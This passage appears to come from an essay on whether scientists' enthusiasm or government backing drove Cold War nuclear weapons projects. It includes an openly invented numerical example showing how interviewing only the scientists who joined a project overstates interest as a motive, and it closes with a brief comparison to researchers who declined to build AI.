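In these cases, backing decided whether a project went ahead, and scientists' interest affected which options existed, who worked on them and how fast the work went. Part of this is almost true by definition, because nobody can build a hydrogen bomb without a government's money and materials. The more informative finding is that keen scientists so often failed to win lasting support. Taylor's group failed to get it despite promising results, and Teller failed to get it for Sundial despite having a laboratory's support. The French scientists waited more than five years before a president became impatient.

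Scientists' interest mattered most before a government made its choice. Khrushchev got his bomb in months because designers had already sketched it, and Truman could approve work on a hydrogen bomb because physicists had kept pursuing the idea. Fitzpatrick similarly argues that the American system of weapons research grew because particular people promoted it, rather than because technology had to develop that way.

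Interest affected speed less consistently. Orion's designers worked out their theory within months because they loved the idea, and Ward seems to have moved quickly too, but Dagens's attachment to his own designs probably slowed the French programme. De Gaulle's pressure did not reliably speed up that programme either, since it gave the work priority but also drove out people who understood it.

Enthusiasm and backing also influence each other. Livermore, which existed partly because of Teller's campaign, later paid for the work on Gnomon. Teller's campaign is the best counterexample to the claim that scientists rarely win backing by themselves, although he had powerful allies. A stronger counterexample would be a large, expensive weapon that scientists persuaded a government to build when that government had no rival.

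Six or seven cases cannot establish a general rule, especially when they were picked to illustrate the question. The cases are also not independent. Ulam helped to invent both the American hydrogen bomb and Orion, Cook worked on the British bomb and helped the French, and everyone after 1952 knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible. The table's empty box is for projects that neither scientists nor governments cared about. Such projects must have existed, at least as proposals, but they left little for historians to study. It is also hard to measure enthusiasm across a whole laboratory when most of the evidence comes from its most prominent members.

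### An invented example

Memoirs and interviews about motives mostly come from people who joined a project, which can make interest in the work look more important than it was. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how.

Suppose 100 scientists receive an offer to work on a new weapon. Each has a score from 0 to 10 for interest in the problem, reward, the threat they see from a rival country, and moral reluctance. A scientist joins if interest, reward and threat add up to more than reluctance.

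| Group | Scientists | Interest | Reward | Threat | Reluctance | Joins? | Would leave without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 8 | Yes (14 against 8) | Threat |
| B | 15 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | Yes (10 against 6) | Interest |
| C | 10 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Yes (12 against 4) | No single motive |
| D | 10 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | Yes (8 against 5) | Reward |
| E | 25 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 | No (7 against 8) | – |
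| F | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | No (3 against 8) | – |

Sixty scientists join. If the problem becomes completely dull and everything else stays the same, the 15 people in group B leave. If only the reward disappears, the 10 in group D leave, and if only the threat disappears, the 25 in group A leave. Threat therefore affects the size of this project most, followed by interest and then reward.

A journalist who interviews the 60 people who joined will get a different impression. If people mention every motive they score at 4 or above, 50 will say they found the problem interesting, 35 will mention the threat and 10 the reward. All of them will be telling the truth, but 35 of the 50 who mention interest would have joined without it.

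The journalist will also miss group E, 25 scientists who have the same interest, reward and moral reluctance as group A but refuse because they see little threat. Comparing the two groups would show that interest can't explain why one joined and the other refused. A journalist who hears only from group A that the work was fascinating might conclude that this was why they joined. The journalist would also overestimate how attractive the problem was to scientists in general, because 83 per cent of those who joined have a high interest score, compared with 75 per cent of all 100 scientists.

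Interest could easily be the most important motive if the numbers were different. With 40 members in group B instead of 15, more people would leave if the work were uninteresting than if there were no threat. The interviews would still show only how many people found the work interesting, not how many came because of it.

To find out whether fascination leads scientists to make dangerous research choices, a researcher would have to include people who were interested and refused. Hans Bethe is valuable to historians of the hydrogen bomb because he at first refused to work on it and later joined. Researchers who were fascinated by AI but decided not to build it would be just as useful to interview, though they are harder to find because they aren't on any AI company's staff list.
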